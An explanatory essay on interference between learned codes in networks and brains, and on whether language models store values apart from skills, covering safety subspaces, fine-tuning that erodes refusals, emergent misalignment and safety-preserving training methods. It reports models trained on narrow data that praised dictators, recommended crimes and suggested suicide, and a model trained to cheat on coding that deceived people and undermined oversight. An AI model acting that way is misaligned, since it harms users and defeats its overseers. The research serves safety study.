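Babadi and Sompolinsky (2014), in *Sparseness and Expansion in Sensory Representations*, studied clustered inputs, where each cluster is one stimulus and the spread within it is noise. They found that random expansion amplifies the noise, more so when the expanded code is sparser. In a lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare, Sompolinsky measures noise as the distance between two versions of a stimulus, divided by the distance between unrelated stimuli. In his example, one random expansion raises the noise from 0.2 to about 0.6. The bottom row of the table gives a similar figure, since (1 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.01) is 0.63. With half the units active, the noise would rise only to about 0.41.

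Adding more units keeps reducing the readout's errors if the inputs are free of noise, but with noisy inputs the errors level off. The input's limited number of dimensions also still affects the expanded codes. If 100 input units feed 1,000 others, for example, the codes for different stimuli are on average as far apart as random codes, but some pairs overlap much more than chance would predict.

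Learned connections can reverse the effect of sparseness on noise. In the version that Sompolinsky describes, the learner knows which inputs belong to the same cluster, though not what answer each cluster needs:

1. Give each cluster μ a random sparse pattern R(μ) in the larger layer.
2. Strengthen the connection from input unit j to output unit i in proportion to Rᵢ(μ) · Sⱼ(μ), where S(μ) is the center of the cluster, and add up these changes over all clusters.
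3. Apply the threshold as before.

For an input x, the total that reaches unit i is then proportional to

Σ Rᵢ(μ) · [S(μ) · x], taken over all clusters.

A noisy input still resembles its own cluster's center much more than the other centers, so it drives the units in that cluster's pattern well above the threshold. With 1% of the units active, almost all the noise disappears. Very sparse codes, which do badly with random connections, now do best.

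The learner has to find out beforehand which differences don't matter, so this doesn't help with a new kind of input. That may partly explain why the granule cells Cholvin and Bartos recorded took days to separate two tracks well. Sompolinsky also found that random expansion works fairly well if recurrent connections clean up its output. This resembles the proposed division of labor between the dentate gyrus and CA3, although pattern completion works only if enough of the original units still fire.

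### Half-alike tasks

Separation can also increase interference if it doesn't go far enough. Suppose a readout has learned to answer 1 for input A, and now has to learn input B, whose code has the same number of active units and shares a fraction *s* of them. Before the lesson, it answers *s* for B. If the right answer for B is also 1, the correction is 1 − *s*, and A's answer shifts by

*s* · (1 − *s*)

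The shift in A's answer is zero if the codes share no units, because nothing carries over, or if they are identical, because there is nothing to correct. It is largest when they share half their units. If the right answer for B is 0 instead, the correction is −*s*, where *s* is the fraction of units shared, and A's answer shifts by −*s*², so more overlap always means more damage.

When two inputs need the same answer and overlap by 90%, training on one shifts the other by 0.09. Reducing their overlap to 50% would raise the shift to 0.25. When two inputs need opposite answers, the same reduction would cut the shift from 0.81 to 0.25. French's context biasing separated codes only when the answers differed, so it avoids the increase for inputs that need the same answer.

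Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, found a similar peak for whole tasks, in networks whose hidden layer also learns. Each task is defined by a small fixed network, called a teacher, that supplies the correct outputs for random inputs. A student network learns from one teacher and then from another. The student has two hidden units and each teacher has one, so the student has room for both tasks. It also has separate output weights for each task, so any forgetting must come from the hidden layer. Task similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two teachers' incoming weights, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.

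Forgetting was worst when the similarity between teachers was intermediate. With unrelated teachers, the student's performance on the first task held steady for a while and then declined somewhat. With identical teachers, it dropped quickly at first because the new output weights were still untrained, but largely recovered. Lee and colleagues suggest that a student can more easily assign one hidden unit to each teacher when the teachers are unrelated. They also cite earlier image recognition experiments that found the most forgetting at intermediate similarity.

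Students learned the second task faster at first when the two teachers were more alike. Most students later stopped improving, and only those whose teachers were nearly unrelated learned the second task well. A student starting from random weights would have learned it without difficulty. Reusing an old code can therefore speed up early learning but limit how well the student eventually learns the task.

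Tasks can also be similar in the features they use or in how they read those features out. Sorting digits into odd and even could use the same features as sorting them into low and high, with a different readout. Counting blue squares and counting red circles need different features but could use the same readout. Lee and colleagues varied both kinds of similarity in larger networks. For a given total similarity, forgetting was worst when the features and the readouts were about equally similar. Which tasks interfered least depended on when forgetting was measured. Peak forgetting during training was lowest for tasks with unrelated features and identical readouts, whereas forgetting at the end of training was lowest for identical tasks.

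### Doing two things at once

Musslick, Saxe and colleagues (2017) argue in *Multitasking Capability Versus Learning Efficiency in Neural Network Architectures* that networks learn related tasks faster when the tasks share hidden units, but that this sharing also prevents the networks from performing those tasks at the same time.

For example, a person might see a color word printed in colored ink and have to press a button for the ink color while saying the word aloud. If both tasks use the same hidden units for colors, the word "green" in red ink activates the units for red and green together, and the hidden layer doesn't indicate which color goes with which response. Separate color units for each task would remove the conflict, but each set would have to learn the colors separately.

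A network can also avoid conflict between tasks that share hidden units by doing one task at a time. *Multitask learning over shared subspaces* describes a design by Musslick and Cohen in which extra units signal the current task and the network learns to inhibit the hidden units that the task doesn't need. Forgetting doesn't cause this conflict, which remains even if the network has learned both tasks perfectly.

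Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) write in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* that people also have more trouble doing two tasks at once when the tasks share structure. In their own experiment, people learned the tasks one after the other.

### Lumpers and splitters

Holton and colleagues had 305 people learn where six fictional plants grow on a ring, in summer and in winter. The winter location was always the same angle from the summer one, such as 120° clockwise. On each trial, participants marked a plant's summer location, saw the right answer, and then did the same for winter. For one plant they never saw the right winter location, so they had to work it out from the rule.

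After 120 trials, six new plants replaced the old ones without warning. For one group the rule stayed the same, for another it shifted by 30°, and for a third by 180°. After another 120 trials, the original plants returned. Participants still saw the correct summer locations but not the winter ones, so their winter answers showed which rule they now applied. Holton and colleagues also trained a small network for each participant on the same sequence of trials.

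When the rule shifted by 30°, the networks learned the new plants quickly but then applied the new rule to the old plants too. When it shifted by 180°, they learned more slowly and afterward went back to the old rule without interference. The hidden layer represented both sets of plants in the same plane after the 30° shift, but after the 180° shift it used two planes at right angles, which took twice as many dimensions.

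People showed a milder form of the same pattern. When the new plants appeared, the average winter error increased less in the 30° group than in the 180° group, by 23° to 41° (95% confidence interval). At the retest, participants in the 30° group were 8 to 31 percentage points more likely to use the new rule on the old plants. This comparison excludes the 14% of participants who never learned the second rule.

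The averages for the 30° group combine two patterns. Of the 80 participants who had learned both rules, 38 mostly applied the new rule to the old plants, and 42 mostly went back to the old rule. Holton and colleagues call the first group lumpers and the second splitters. The researchers reproduced much of the difference by changing the size of the networks' initial weights. A network with small initial weights builds a compact code that reflects the structure of the task (the "rich" regime). A network with large initial weights mostly relies on its initial random code (the "lazy" regime). Accuracy in the table is 1 for a perfect answer and 0 for one on the opposite side of the ring.

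| Measure | Lumpers | Splitters | Rich networks | Lazy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in winter accuracy when new plants appeared | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Accuracy on the plant with no winter feedback | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy on summer locations | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Plants placed in the correct half of the experiment | 76% | 90% | – | – |
| Angle between the planes for the two sets of plants | – | – | 0.5° | 75° |

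The lumpers did better on everything that depended on the rule, while the splitters were better at remembering individual plants. A difference in effort can't easily explain this, because each group did better on some measures. The splitters seem to have relied more on memorizing locations, which protected them from interference but made them worse at using the rule, even within the first task, when there was no other rule to confuse it with.

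However, the retest can't show whether the lumpers had lost the old rule. Someone who remembered it perfectly might have concluded that the rule had changed for all the plants, and nothing in the retest would have corrected them. The lumpers' poorer memory for when each plant first appeared suggests that they had merged the two sets, but it doesn't establish that they had lost the old rule. The experiment also took only about 35 minutes, so nobody knows whether the same people would be lumpers in another task. Without brain recordings, the link between splitters and lazy networks is based only on behavior.

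*The effects of task similarity during representation learning* also found interference, in both people and a network, between tasks whose relevant dimensions were similar but not identical. When the relevant dimensions were identical, the network learned faster if the tasks also had a similar structure.

### Different directions in the same units

After the 180° shift, Holton's networks kept the two sets of plants apart without any built-in division of the hidden units. Two codes can use all the same units and still be orthogonal, meaning that their dot product is zero, as Lewandowsky's inputs of −1 and 1 can be. Using disjoint sets of active units also makes codes orthogonal, and it is the only way to do so if activations can't be negative.

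Neurons can't fire at negative rates, but their rates can rise above or fall below a baseline. Suppose two neurons normally fire five times a second. In one task, a relevant feature of size x raises both rates to 5 + x. In another task, a feature of size y changes them to 5 + y and 5 − y. Although both neurons take part in both tasks, the sum of their rates depends only on x and the difference only on y.

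This protects old learning only if the baseline doesn't contribute to the weight changes. An ordinary training step on the second task changes the weights in proportion to (5 + y, 5 − y), and the two fives would affect the first task. Subtracting the baseline first, as inhibition might do in the brain, leaves a change in the direction (1, −1), which does not affect the first task.

Orthogonal directions let tasks share some directions and keep others separate. They don't add capacity, since 1,000 units have at most 1,000 orthogonal directions.

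*Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (Flesch, Juechems and colleagues, 2022) reports signs of this in people. In the study, 32 participants decided whether to plant trees that varied in how many leaves and branches they had. The color of a frame around the picture showed which feature mattered. Participants learned the task by trial and error, and their accuracy rose from 64% before training to 88% in a brain scanner.

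In parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex, activity patterns varied mostly with the feature that was relevant at the time, and the directions for leaves and branches were at right angles. In early visual areas, a decoder trained to read a feature when it was relevant could also read it when it was irrelevant, but this did not work reliably in the frontal and parietal areas. The brain therefore seems to use much the same visual code for both tasks and to separate them later, when it has to decide. Learning to see branches better could then help with both tasks without mixing up the two decisions.

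Each scan measurement averages over many neurons, so the scans don't show whether the same neurons serve both tasks. But many prefrontal neurons respond to mixtures of task variables, so the two tasks plausibly share neurons. Flesch and colleagues also reanalyzed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. They found strong support for orthogonal directions in one monkey, while activity in the other mostly followed a single feature.

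They also trained networks on a simplified version of the task. Rich networks developed the same orthogonal arrangement as the frontal and parietal areas. Lazy networks learned up to ten times faster but tolerated noisy inputs less well, as one would expect from a random expansion.

Rich learning merged the tasks in Holton's 30° condition but separated them in Flesch and colleagues' study. Flesch and colleagues mixed the two tasks during training and signaled which one applied, and the same tree could need opposite answers in the two tasks. Holton's networks learned one rule and then a slightly different one for other plants, so training did not require them to keep both. How the learner is trained may therefore matter as much as the type of code.

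### When separation is worth its price

A rough calculation shows how much overlap is best. Suppose a lesson raises the answer for a new input from 0 to 1, and that the code of each related input overlaps with the new one by *s*. The answers to the related inputs then all rise by *s*. If a related input is still unlearned and also needs the answer 1, its squared error falls from 1 to (1 − *s*)². If the network already answers it correctly, its squared error rises from 0 to *s*². With *p* as the fraction of related inputs that are unlearned and need the same answer, and correct answers for the rest, the average error after the lesson is

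*p* · (1 − *s*)² + (1 − *p*) · *s*²

For a learner that knows nothing yet, the best overlap *s* between similar inputs equals *p*, the probability that they need the same answer. If nine tenths of birds can fly, the best overlap between similar birds is 0.9 for someone who knows nothing about birds. Once that person has learned about 80% of them, the best overlap falls to 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18. Separation is therefore more useful when the learner already knows a lot, and when similar inputs often need different answers.

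Experiments on newborn granule cells support the point about similar inputs. *Adult hippocampal neurogenesis and pattern separation in DG* (McAvoy, Besnard and Sahay, 2015) reports that adding or removing these cells changes how well mice tell two chambers apart only when the chambers are alike, as with the locations in Clelland's study.

The calculation covers a single lesson with no later practice. If the learner can keep practicing old examples alongside new ones, much of the damage from overlap is temporary, and separation helps less. Separation helps more when old examples are unavailable or when two tasks must run at the same time. More overlap is better when inputs are very noisy, unless the learner already ignores irrelevant variation.

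Values are a difficult case because a code that completely protected a learner's honesty from changing while it learned a new skill might also prevent that honesty from influencing how the learner used the skill.

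## Whether brains and language models store values apart from skills

Some people behave very differently after brain damage yet keep most of their intellect. Similarly, removing a tiny fraction of a language model's weights can sharply reduce its harmful answers while leaving most of its abilities intact. Both results suggest that values (the priorities and norms that guide conduct) are stored apart from skills. But damage is a poor test of whether learning a skill will overwrite a value. Training a language model is a better test, and training on narrow or even harmless material often changes the model's conduct.

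### Damage is a different test from learning

The classic evidence for separate storage is a double dissociation, in which damage to one place impairs conduct but not skill, and damage to another place does the reverse. If damage only ever impairs one of the two, that one may be more demanding rather than stored separately.

A perfect double dissociation between values and skills doesn't show that learning a skill will leave values unchanged. Suppose a network has three hidden units and one output, with output weights (1,0,1). A situation that calls for honesty has the code (1,1,0), and a bicycle repair has the code (0,1,1). The output is correctly 1 for both. Removing the first unit changes only the honesty answer to 0, and removing the third changes only the repair answer to 0. Now suppose repairing a new kind of bicycle has the same code as the first repair but needs the answer 2. Training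 adds ½ to the second and third weights, which also raises the honesty answer from 1 to 1½ because both codes use the second unit. Removing that unit before training would have changed neither answer, because its output weight was 0.

Damage can also make two functions look less separate than they are. If the codes are (1,1) and (1,−1) and the weights are (1,0), both answers are 1, and removing the first unit reduces both to 0. Yet the codes are orthogonal, so training on one leaves the answer to the other unchanged.

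The direct test is to measure a learner's values, teach it a skill, and measure the values again. The patient studies described below did not do this.

### Skills without memories

The best-known dissociation in human memory is between skills and memories of events. Henry Molaison became severely amnesic after a surgeon removed much of his hippocampus on both sides. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star that he could see only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although he didn't remember having done it before.

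Knowlton, Mangels and Squire (1996), in *A Neostriatal Habit Learning System in Humans*, found a double dissociation. People with amnesia learned normally to predict an outcome from combinations of cues but remembered little about the training. People with Parkinson's disease, which damages the basal ganglia, remembered the training but failed to learn the predictions.

This fits complementary learning systems theory, but it doesn't separate skills from values and, if anything, groups them together. In *Do Alcoholic Korsakoff's Syndrome Patients Acquire Affective Reactions?* (Johnson, Kim and Risse, 1985), amnesic patients heard about a good man and a bad man. They later preferred the good one, although they could recall little of what they had heard. Liking a person is much simpler than valuing honesty, but the result shows that at least some preferences, like skills, can form without normal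 memory for events.

### Conduct after frontal damage

Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, comes closer to separating values from skills. Eslinger and Damasio (1985), in *Severe Disturbance of Higher Cognition After Bilateral Frontal Lobe Ablation*, described a successful accountant, E.V.R., who lost much of this region in an operation for a brain tumor. Afterward he still scored well above average on intelligence tests, but he went bankrupt after a bad business partnership, couldn't keep a job and divorced twice.

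Saver and Damasio reported in 1991 that E.V.R. could reason about social and moral problems in the laboratory as well as other people could. The damage had spared his knowledge of norms but impaired something he needed to act on them. *Impairment of Social and Moral Behavior Related to Early Damage in Human Prefrontal Cortex* (Anderson and colleagues, 1999) describes two adults who had suffered similar damage before they were 16 months old. They also behaved badly despite normal basic intellect, but unlike E.V.R., they reasoned poorly about moral problems. The damaged region may therefore matter for learning norms as well as for following them, though two patients are weak evidence.

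Frontotemporal dementia, which gradually destroys parts of the frontal and temporal lobes, often changes a person's conduct before it seriously affects their memory. Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, surveyed 248 family members of people with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease, or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement. Relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia reported the largest changes in identity. Across the diseases, moral change was the main predictor of whether the patient seemed like a different person, while memory loss had no measurable effect.

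The study shows that moral traits and memory can decline separately, and that families care more about moral traits. It is weaker evidence about whether the brain stores the two separately, because the ratings relied on what relatives observed and the diseases affect large areas of the brain.

Moral conduct also does not seem to depend on one place in the brain. In *Lesion Network Localization of Criminal Behavior*, Darby and colleagues (2018) examined 17 people who began committing crimes after brain damage. The damage was in different places, but all of them are normally connected to the same network. Losing any of several parts of a network can change conduct, even if none of those parts stores values.

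### The same signals for many choices

The region that E.V.R. lost is also involved in choices that have nothing to do with morality. According to Fellows and Farah (2007), people with damage there are less consistent even about simple preferences, such as which of two foods they like better.

Brain scans of healthy people give similar evidence. Chib and colleagues (2009) had people make choices involving food, money and small consumer goods, and found that activity in overlapping parts of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose with the value of all three. Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013) combined 206 scanning studies and found that activity in this region tracked how much people valued many kinds of reward.

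Shenhav and Greene (2010) extended this to moral judgments. People in a scanner judged whether it was acceptable to sacrifice one life to save others, while the number of others and their chances of dying varied. Activity in the same region followed the expected number of lives at stake, much as it follows expected winnings in gambling studies.

Two choices could raise activity in the same region while using different neurons, so McNamee, Rangel and O'Doherty (2013) looked at patterns of activity. In one part of the medial prefrontal cortex, the pattern that signaled a high value was the same for different kinds of goods. In a lower part, the patterns for food and consumer goods were separate. The brain seems to have both shared and separate codes for value, although each scan measurement averages over many neurons.

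In these studies, "value" means how much someone wants something at the moment of choice. A lasting commitment to honesty is different, but it still has to compete with other wants to affect behavior. A shared signal would let a person weigh keeping a promise against earning money, which would be difficult if the brain represented the two entirely separately.

### Looking for a safety subspace

In language models, researchers can change any weight, continue training and test the model again. Most measure a model's values by its safety behavior, mainly whether it declines harmful requests. A safety subspace would be a limited set of directions, in the weights or activations, that this behavior depends on but other abilities don't.

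Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for directions specific to safety in the weights of five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They took the difference in weights between each original model and its aligned version, which its developers had trained to be helpful and harmless, then split this difference into directions and ranked them by size. If the largest directions were specific to safety, harmful training should have changed the weights along them more than useful training did.

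They fine-tuned each aligned model on 20,000 math problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs. The share of the weight change along the top-ranked directions was about the same for both, and no larger than the share along random directions. They then kept only part of each change. The table shows the results when they kept a quarter of the directions, either the top-ranked ones or a random selection. Harmfulness is scored from 1 to 5.

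| Model | Math accuracy: before / random / top / full change | Harmfulness: before / random / top / full change |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13% / 16% / 21% / 36% | 2.80 / 3.11 / 3.29 / 4.07 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47% / 50% / 53% / 61% | 1.55 / 1.66 / 1.80 / 2.09 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61% / 63% / 64% / 72% | 1.47 / 1.55 / 1.71 / 2.16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74% / 75% / 74% / 81% | 1.30 / 1.44 / 1.56 / 2.12 |
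| Llama 2 7B | 20% / 23% / 24% / 30% | 1.74 / 1.91 / 2.34 / 3.41 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions strengthen whatever the model is learning, good or bad. This fits the two smallest models, but in the two largest, the top directions had a clearly larger effect than random ones only on harmfulness. In Llama 2 7B, the top directions raised harmfulness by 0.60, compared with 0.17 for random directions, but raised math accuracy by only 4 points, compared with 3. The top directions may therefore be somewhat specific to safety in larger models, though far from exclusive to it.

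Their other tests also failed to find a separate subspace. When they trained on a mixture of math and harmful examples and then removed the top directions from the weight change, harmfulness fell, but so did math accuracy. They also measured how much the main directions of different weight changes overlapped, from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (identical). Alignment and harmful training change safety in opposite ways, so a safety subspace should have made their overlap the largest, but it never was. In the aligned models, the greatest overlap was between harmful training and math training.

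The last test compared the activity that different prompts evoked. Activity from one set of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with activity from a second harmful set than with activity from math problems. The prompts may still be easy to tell apart, but interference depends on the overlap, as it does with the granule cells.

Earlier researchers reported that safety depends on particular neurons, layers or directions. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that some directions strongly control refusals in a given model, but they do not accept that these directions are used only for safety or stay the same after more training. Some studies report that freezing the supposed safety parts gives good protection, while others find it insufficient.

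Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, froze different shares of the weights in a safety-trained Llama 2 7B before fine-tuning it on another task. With nothing frozen, its average score for harmful behavior afterward was 54. Freezing 10% of the weights lowered the score to 34, 30% to 21, and 50% to 18. If safety depended on a small set of individual weights, freezing the most relevant tenth should have protected nearly all of it. However, some of the remaining damage could have occurred because even frozen weights produce different outputs when earlier layers change.

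### A few weights with a large effect

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found much more separation. They scored each weight by how much setting it to zero would reduce the model's ability to produce harmful answers, and excluded weights that mattered for ordinary tasks. Removing the top-scoring weights, roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000, made harmful answers much rarer. Most other abilities suffered little, although the model got worse at following instructions and refused more harmless requests.

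Removing weights identified from one type of harm, such as malware, also reduced other types, such as hate speech. The weights for harmful output were much more clearly separated from those for other abilities in aligned models than in models without alignment training, which suggests that the training creates the separation. The same method could not remove factual knowledge without damaging other abilities, so it doesn't find a separate set of weights for everything.

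This is compatible with the results of Ponkshe and colleagues, who compared the largest directions of change and could easily have missed a set of weights this small. The separation also results partly from the method, which excluded shared weights from the start. Orgad and colleagues compare their experiment to studies of brain damage and say it shows the weights are necessary for harmful answers, but not sufficient. A model with only those weights would produce nothing sensible.

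Unlike a patient, the damaged model could be retrained, and fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the behavior. The dissociation was real, but it gave little protection against later learning, which could rebuild the behavior from the knowledge that remained.

The damaged models could also still recognize harmful requests and explain the risks. E.V.R. kept his knowledge of norms while his conduct got worse. In both cases, knowing what is harmful was at least partly separate from acting on it.

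### Why harmless training weakens refusals

Fine-tuning on harmless data can undo a model's safety training, which matters for protecting its values. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B extra safety training until it produced no harmful answers on a standard test. After they fine-tuned all its weights on 100 ordinary instructions with harmless answers, it gave harmful answers to 85.7% of the test's requests.

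The model's accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell from 66% to 52%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. That loss is not trivial, but it is smaller than the loss of refusals, most of which disappeared.

Guo and colleagues translated the activity in each layer into the words it favored. In the fine-tuned model, support for refusing still grew through the middle and late layers, but support for complying grew earlier and ended up stronger. Ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful answers back to 0%. Together, these results suggest that much of the earlier training survived, though the quick recovery alone would be weak evidence because refusing may be easy to learn from scratch.

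They argue that the damage occurs near the output, where the model turns its recognition of harm into a refusal. In the last layer, refusals became about 11 times as sensitive to small changes in the most sensitive direction of one set of weights, while answers to science questions became 1.2 times as sensitive. Copying the final layer's activity from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 97% of its preference for refusing. This second result is weak evidence for where the damage occurred, because almost nothing happens after the final layer except the choice of words, so copying its activity would restore refusals wherever the damage was.

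Gradient overlap explains some of the damage. When Guo and colleagues chose the harmless examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training, the rate of harmful answers was 54%, compared with 83% for random examples. Most of the damage remained even with this selection.

One possible reason is that the overlap changes during training. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how training can later change weights that it leaves unchanged at first. Suppose the output for a new task is w₁ · (1 + w₂) and should be 1, both weights start at zero, and safety depends on w₂. At the start, changing w₂ has no effect on the output, so the first training step changes only w₁, perhaps to 0.1. Now w₂ affects the output, so the next step changes both weights.

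They prove that when the new task's loss curves in this way, movement in the safety-sensitive directions early in training grows at least as fast as the square of training time, and the damage at least as fast as the fourth power. At the fourth-power rate, doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. They call the damage inevitable under these conditions, but they could not check how often the conditions hold because measuring the curvature of a large model takes too much computation. Their experiments instead measured how far the total weight change extended in the sensitive directions. This measure mostly distinguished harmful from safe training data when they trained all the weights, but not when they used LoRA.

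### Insecure code and bad advice

Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training changes a model's conduct on unrelated topics, is evidence that values and skills share storage in language models. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure answers. When asked about other topics, the fine-tuned model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a wider set of 48.

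When Betley and colleagues changed the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a security course, the broad effect largely disappeared. The coding was the same, so practicing that skill did not change the model's conduct. The first model's conduct apparently changed because it gave insecure code to people who hadn't asked for it.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the result and reported the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to divide GPT-4o's activity into 2.1 million features and looked for those that became more active after the training. The most influential one responded to text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the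 misaligned models made such answers less frequent.

Researchers have suggested that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text. Training it to give bad advice about cars may make a bad character more active, because that is an easy way to produce such advice, but the same character also affects the model's answers on other subjects.

Later work on smaller models supports this. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four models trained on bad medical, legal or security advice. Features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became stronger, while features for refusing, empathy and being an assistant became weaker. Strengthening a single feature made 62% of one model's answers misaligned, more than any of the bad-advice training did. But only about a fifth of the features they selected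 had such an effect, and most of the features that changed had no obvious connection to values.

The different lessons also depend on some of the same parts of the model. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, one each on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked 368 attention heads in each copy by their contribution to misalignment, and three heads were in the top five in every copy. Restoring the original output of the top five heads reduced misaligned answers from 51% to 13% in the financial model, 42% to 11% in the sports model and 39% to 23% in the medical model. Restoring random heads in the same layers had little effect. The final test used only nine questions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

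Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the shared part before any harmful training. He had a 14-billion-parameter model process identical text after describing the text's author as either reckless or cautious, and recorded the difference in the model's activity. Across four unrelated topics, including code, the main directions of this difference overlapped by 51%, compared with less than 0.1% expected by chance. Blocking these directions throughout training on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behavior it was being trained on.

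In that experiment, the narrow lesson and the general character could not be separated. Orgad and colleagues had more success by removing a small set of weights before training, which reduced broad misalignment while letting the model learn the narrow behavior. Whether the two can be separated may therefore depend on the method and the model. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the contrast between malicious and educational code in his model's answers, so that result may not hold for smaller models.

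In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) connect the effect more directly to overlapping codes. Before narrow training, they measured how much of each test question's activity lay in the main directions of the training questions' activity. When the overlap was greater, training changed the test question's activity in ways more like the changes for the training questions. Overlap explained about 84% of the variation in a middle layer, compared with 3% for random directions, but only 26% in the last layer. This is what we would expect from the first-order rule, although the measure covers the direction of the changes, not whether the answers became harmful.

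They also say that some emergent misalignment may be ordinary forgetting of safety training. They trained models on the most upvoted or most downvoted answers to chemistry questions in an online forum. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too, which is unlikely to come from imitating a bad character.

Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, though. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Training on bad advice made this version about as misaligned as the ordinary one.

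These experiments show that models apply the same values across many subjects, which is useful when the values are good. They are weaker evidence that values share storage with skills, because giving insecure code to an unsuspecting user is itself bad conduct. Guo and colleagues provide clearer evidence of shared storage because their examples were harmless.

### What refusal leaves out

Refusing harmful requests is easy to measure, but it is only a small part of having good values. A model can fail to refuse without having broadly bad values. Before it was trained on bad advice, the version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse scored only 7% on the misalignment test, mostly because of a few specific problems, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user.

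A model can also refuse for poor reasons. One that refused everything would get a perfect safety score but be useless. After Orgad and colleagues damaged models, those models refused more harmless questions about finance, which does not suggest better values.

Refusals also depend heavily on the first few words of an answer. When Guo and colleagues made the model begin each answer with an apology after the harmless fine-tuning, the share of harmful answers fell from 86% to 35% without any change to the model's weights. A commitment to avoiding harm should not depend so much on how an answer starts. Refusals may therefore be more fragile than other values, so their loss after 100 examples may exaggerate how easily training overwrites those values.

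A test can also miss misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on programming problems. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, which checks for malicious or illegal suggestions, but it deceived people and undermined oversight more often. A test of refusals alone could easily have missed this.

Honesty, fairness and loyalty mostly affect how a model does tasks it has agreed to do. For example, someone who asks for a financial summary wants the model to include the bad news, but refusal tests don't measure whether it does. The experiments on safety subspaces mainly measured harmful answers, so they don't show whether honesty is more or less entangled with skills than refusal is.

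## Training methods that keep values apart from new skills

Developers can't assume that a model stores its values separately from its skills, but they can try to protect those values by restricting which weight changes later training makes. Several such methods preserve refusals of harmful requests much better than ordinary fine-tuning does. It is less clear whether the model also refuses harmful requests that involve its new skills.

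### Weight changes that cancel out

A projection method allows only weight changes that have no effect on the inputs that matter. For one layer with weight matrix W, it works as follows:

1. Run prompts that call for the protected behavior through the model, and record the activity entering the layer. Each recorded pattern becomes a column of a matrix X.
2. Find the directions that these patterns span, and build a matrix P that removes them, so that P · X = 0.
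3. During later training, replace every weight change ΔW with ΔW · P.

The layer's output on the recorded patterns is then (W + ΔW · P) · X = W · X for any ΔW, because P keeps only the null space, the directions in which no recorded pattern has any component. If every trained layer is updated this way, each layer passes the same activity to the next as before, and the model's output on the recorded prompts stays the same.

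Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output. The protected pattern is (1, 0), and a new skill uses the pattern (0.6, 0.8). To raise the new pattern's output by 1, ordinary training adds (0.6, 0.8) to the weights, which also raises the protected pattern's output by 0.6. The projection sets the first component of the change to zero. Training then has to add (0, 1.25) to raise the new pattern's output by 1, and the protected pattern's output doesn't change.

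The pattern halfway between the old and new ones is (0.8, 0.4), and its output rises by 0.5. This is half the change a full overwrite would cause, which is too much if the pattern should keep the old behavior and too little if it should produce the new one. The projection protects only what the developer recorded, so the output for any other pattern changes according to its similarity to the old and new patterns.

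The closer the new pattern is to the protected one, the larger the weight change required to learn it, and the more that change affects unprotected inputs. A new skill that used only the pattern (1, 0) would be impossible to learn.

### Freezing and projecting in a language model

*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GuardSpace, a method that combines frozen weights with a projection. GuardSpace runs 520 harmful requests through a safety-trained model and records the resulting activations, X. It then uses the singular value decomposition of W · X · Xᵀ to split each weight matrix W into components, ranked by how much they contribute to the layer's output on harmful requests. It freezes all but the 128 lowest-ranked components, which become the starting point for a LoRA module. A projection built from another 520 prompts restricts what the module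 can change.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on math problems, with and without harmful examples in the training data. They then counted the model's harmful answers to new malicious requests. AsFT in the table is an earlier method that penalizes changes in harmful directions.

| Method | Harmful answers, clean data | Math accuracy, clean data | Harmful answers, 10% harmful data | Math accuracy, 10% harmful data |
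|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 8.8% | 24.6% | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| AsFT | 2.4% | 23.2% | 14.4% | 26.0% |
| GuardSpace | 2.8% | 26.0% | 3.6% | 28.0% |

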